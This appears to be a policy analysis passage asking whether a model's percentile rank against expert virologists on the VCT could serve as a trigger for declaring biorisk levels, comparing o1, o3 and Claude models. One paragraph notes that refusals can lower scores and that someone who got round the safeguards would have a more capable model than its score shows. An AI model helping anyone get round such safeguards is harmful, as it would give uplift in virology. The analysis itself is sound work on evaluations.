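No other developer or government appears to use a VCT score as a formal trigger. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that warn when a model may be approaching a critical level, but doesn't say in its framework which scores they correspond to. The European Commission's AI Office will receive the VCT among its evaluations, but receiving the test doesn't commit the office to a pass mark.

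### Would a rule at the 90th percentile have worked?

Suppose developers had agreed to declare a risk level of High, or its equivalent, for any model at or above the 90th percentile. Four models in the table have both a percentile and a declared level. The rule matches the developers' declared levels for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but not o3.

All four models were below the developers' thresholds, so a rule that never declared any model dangerous would also have matched every decision. A proper test of the 90th percentile would need the percentiles of models that developers did place at the higher level, such as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

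SecureBio's statements limit what those percentiles could be. o3 outscored 34 of the panel's 36 virologists. ChatGPT agent, if SecureBio ranked it, outscored at most 35. A percentile rule could therefore put o3 below High and ChatGPT agent at High only if the agent outscored exactly 35 virologists, one more than o3, and the cut-off lay between the 94th and 97th percentiles.

A threshold at the 90th percentile is no more reliable. A model would have to outscore 33 of the 36 experts, and o1 outscored 32. The 95% confidence intervals are about 75 to 96% for o1 and 82 to 98% for o3. Both include 90%, so results from this panel can't reliably show that one model is above the threshold and the other below it.

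The rule does better if it requires only some safeguards rather than a declaration of High. OpenAI says it had added protections to its latest models by April 2025, about when the rule would have required them. The rule would also have flagged o3 a month before Anthropic activated its higher protections and three months before OpenAI treated a model as High, and that earlier warning might have been useful.

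Any such rule would have to specify which version of a model to test. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses as often as Claude Opus 4 could score below the cut-off because of the safeguards the rule is supposed to trigger. Anyone who got round those safeguards would have a model far more capable than its score indicated. OpenAI avoids this problem in its own tests by using a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds.

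A percentile ranking would work better as a trigger for closer study, like OpenAI's indicative thresholds, than as a basis for declaring a risk level. A threshold at the 90th percentile would have flagged o3 in April 2025 but not o1. By now it would probably flag every new flagship model, so it could no longer help a developer decide which to study first.
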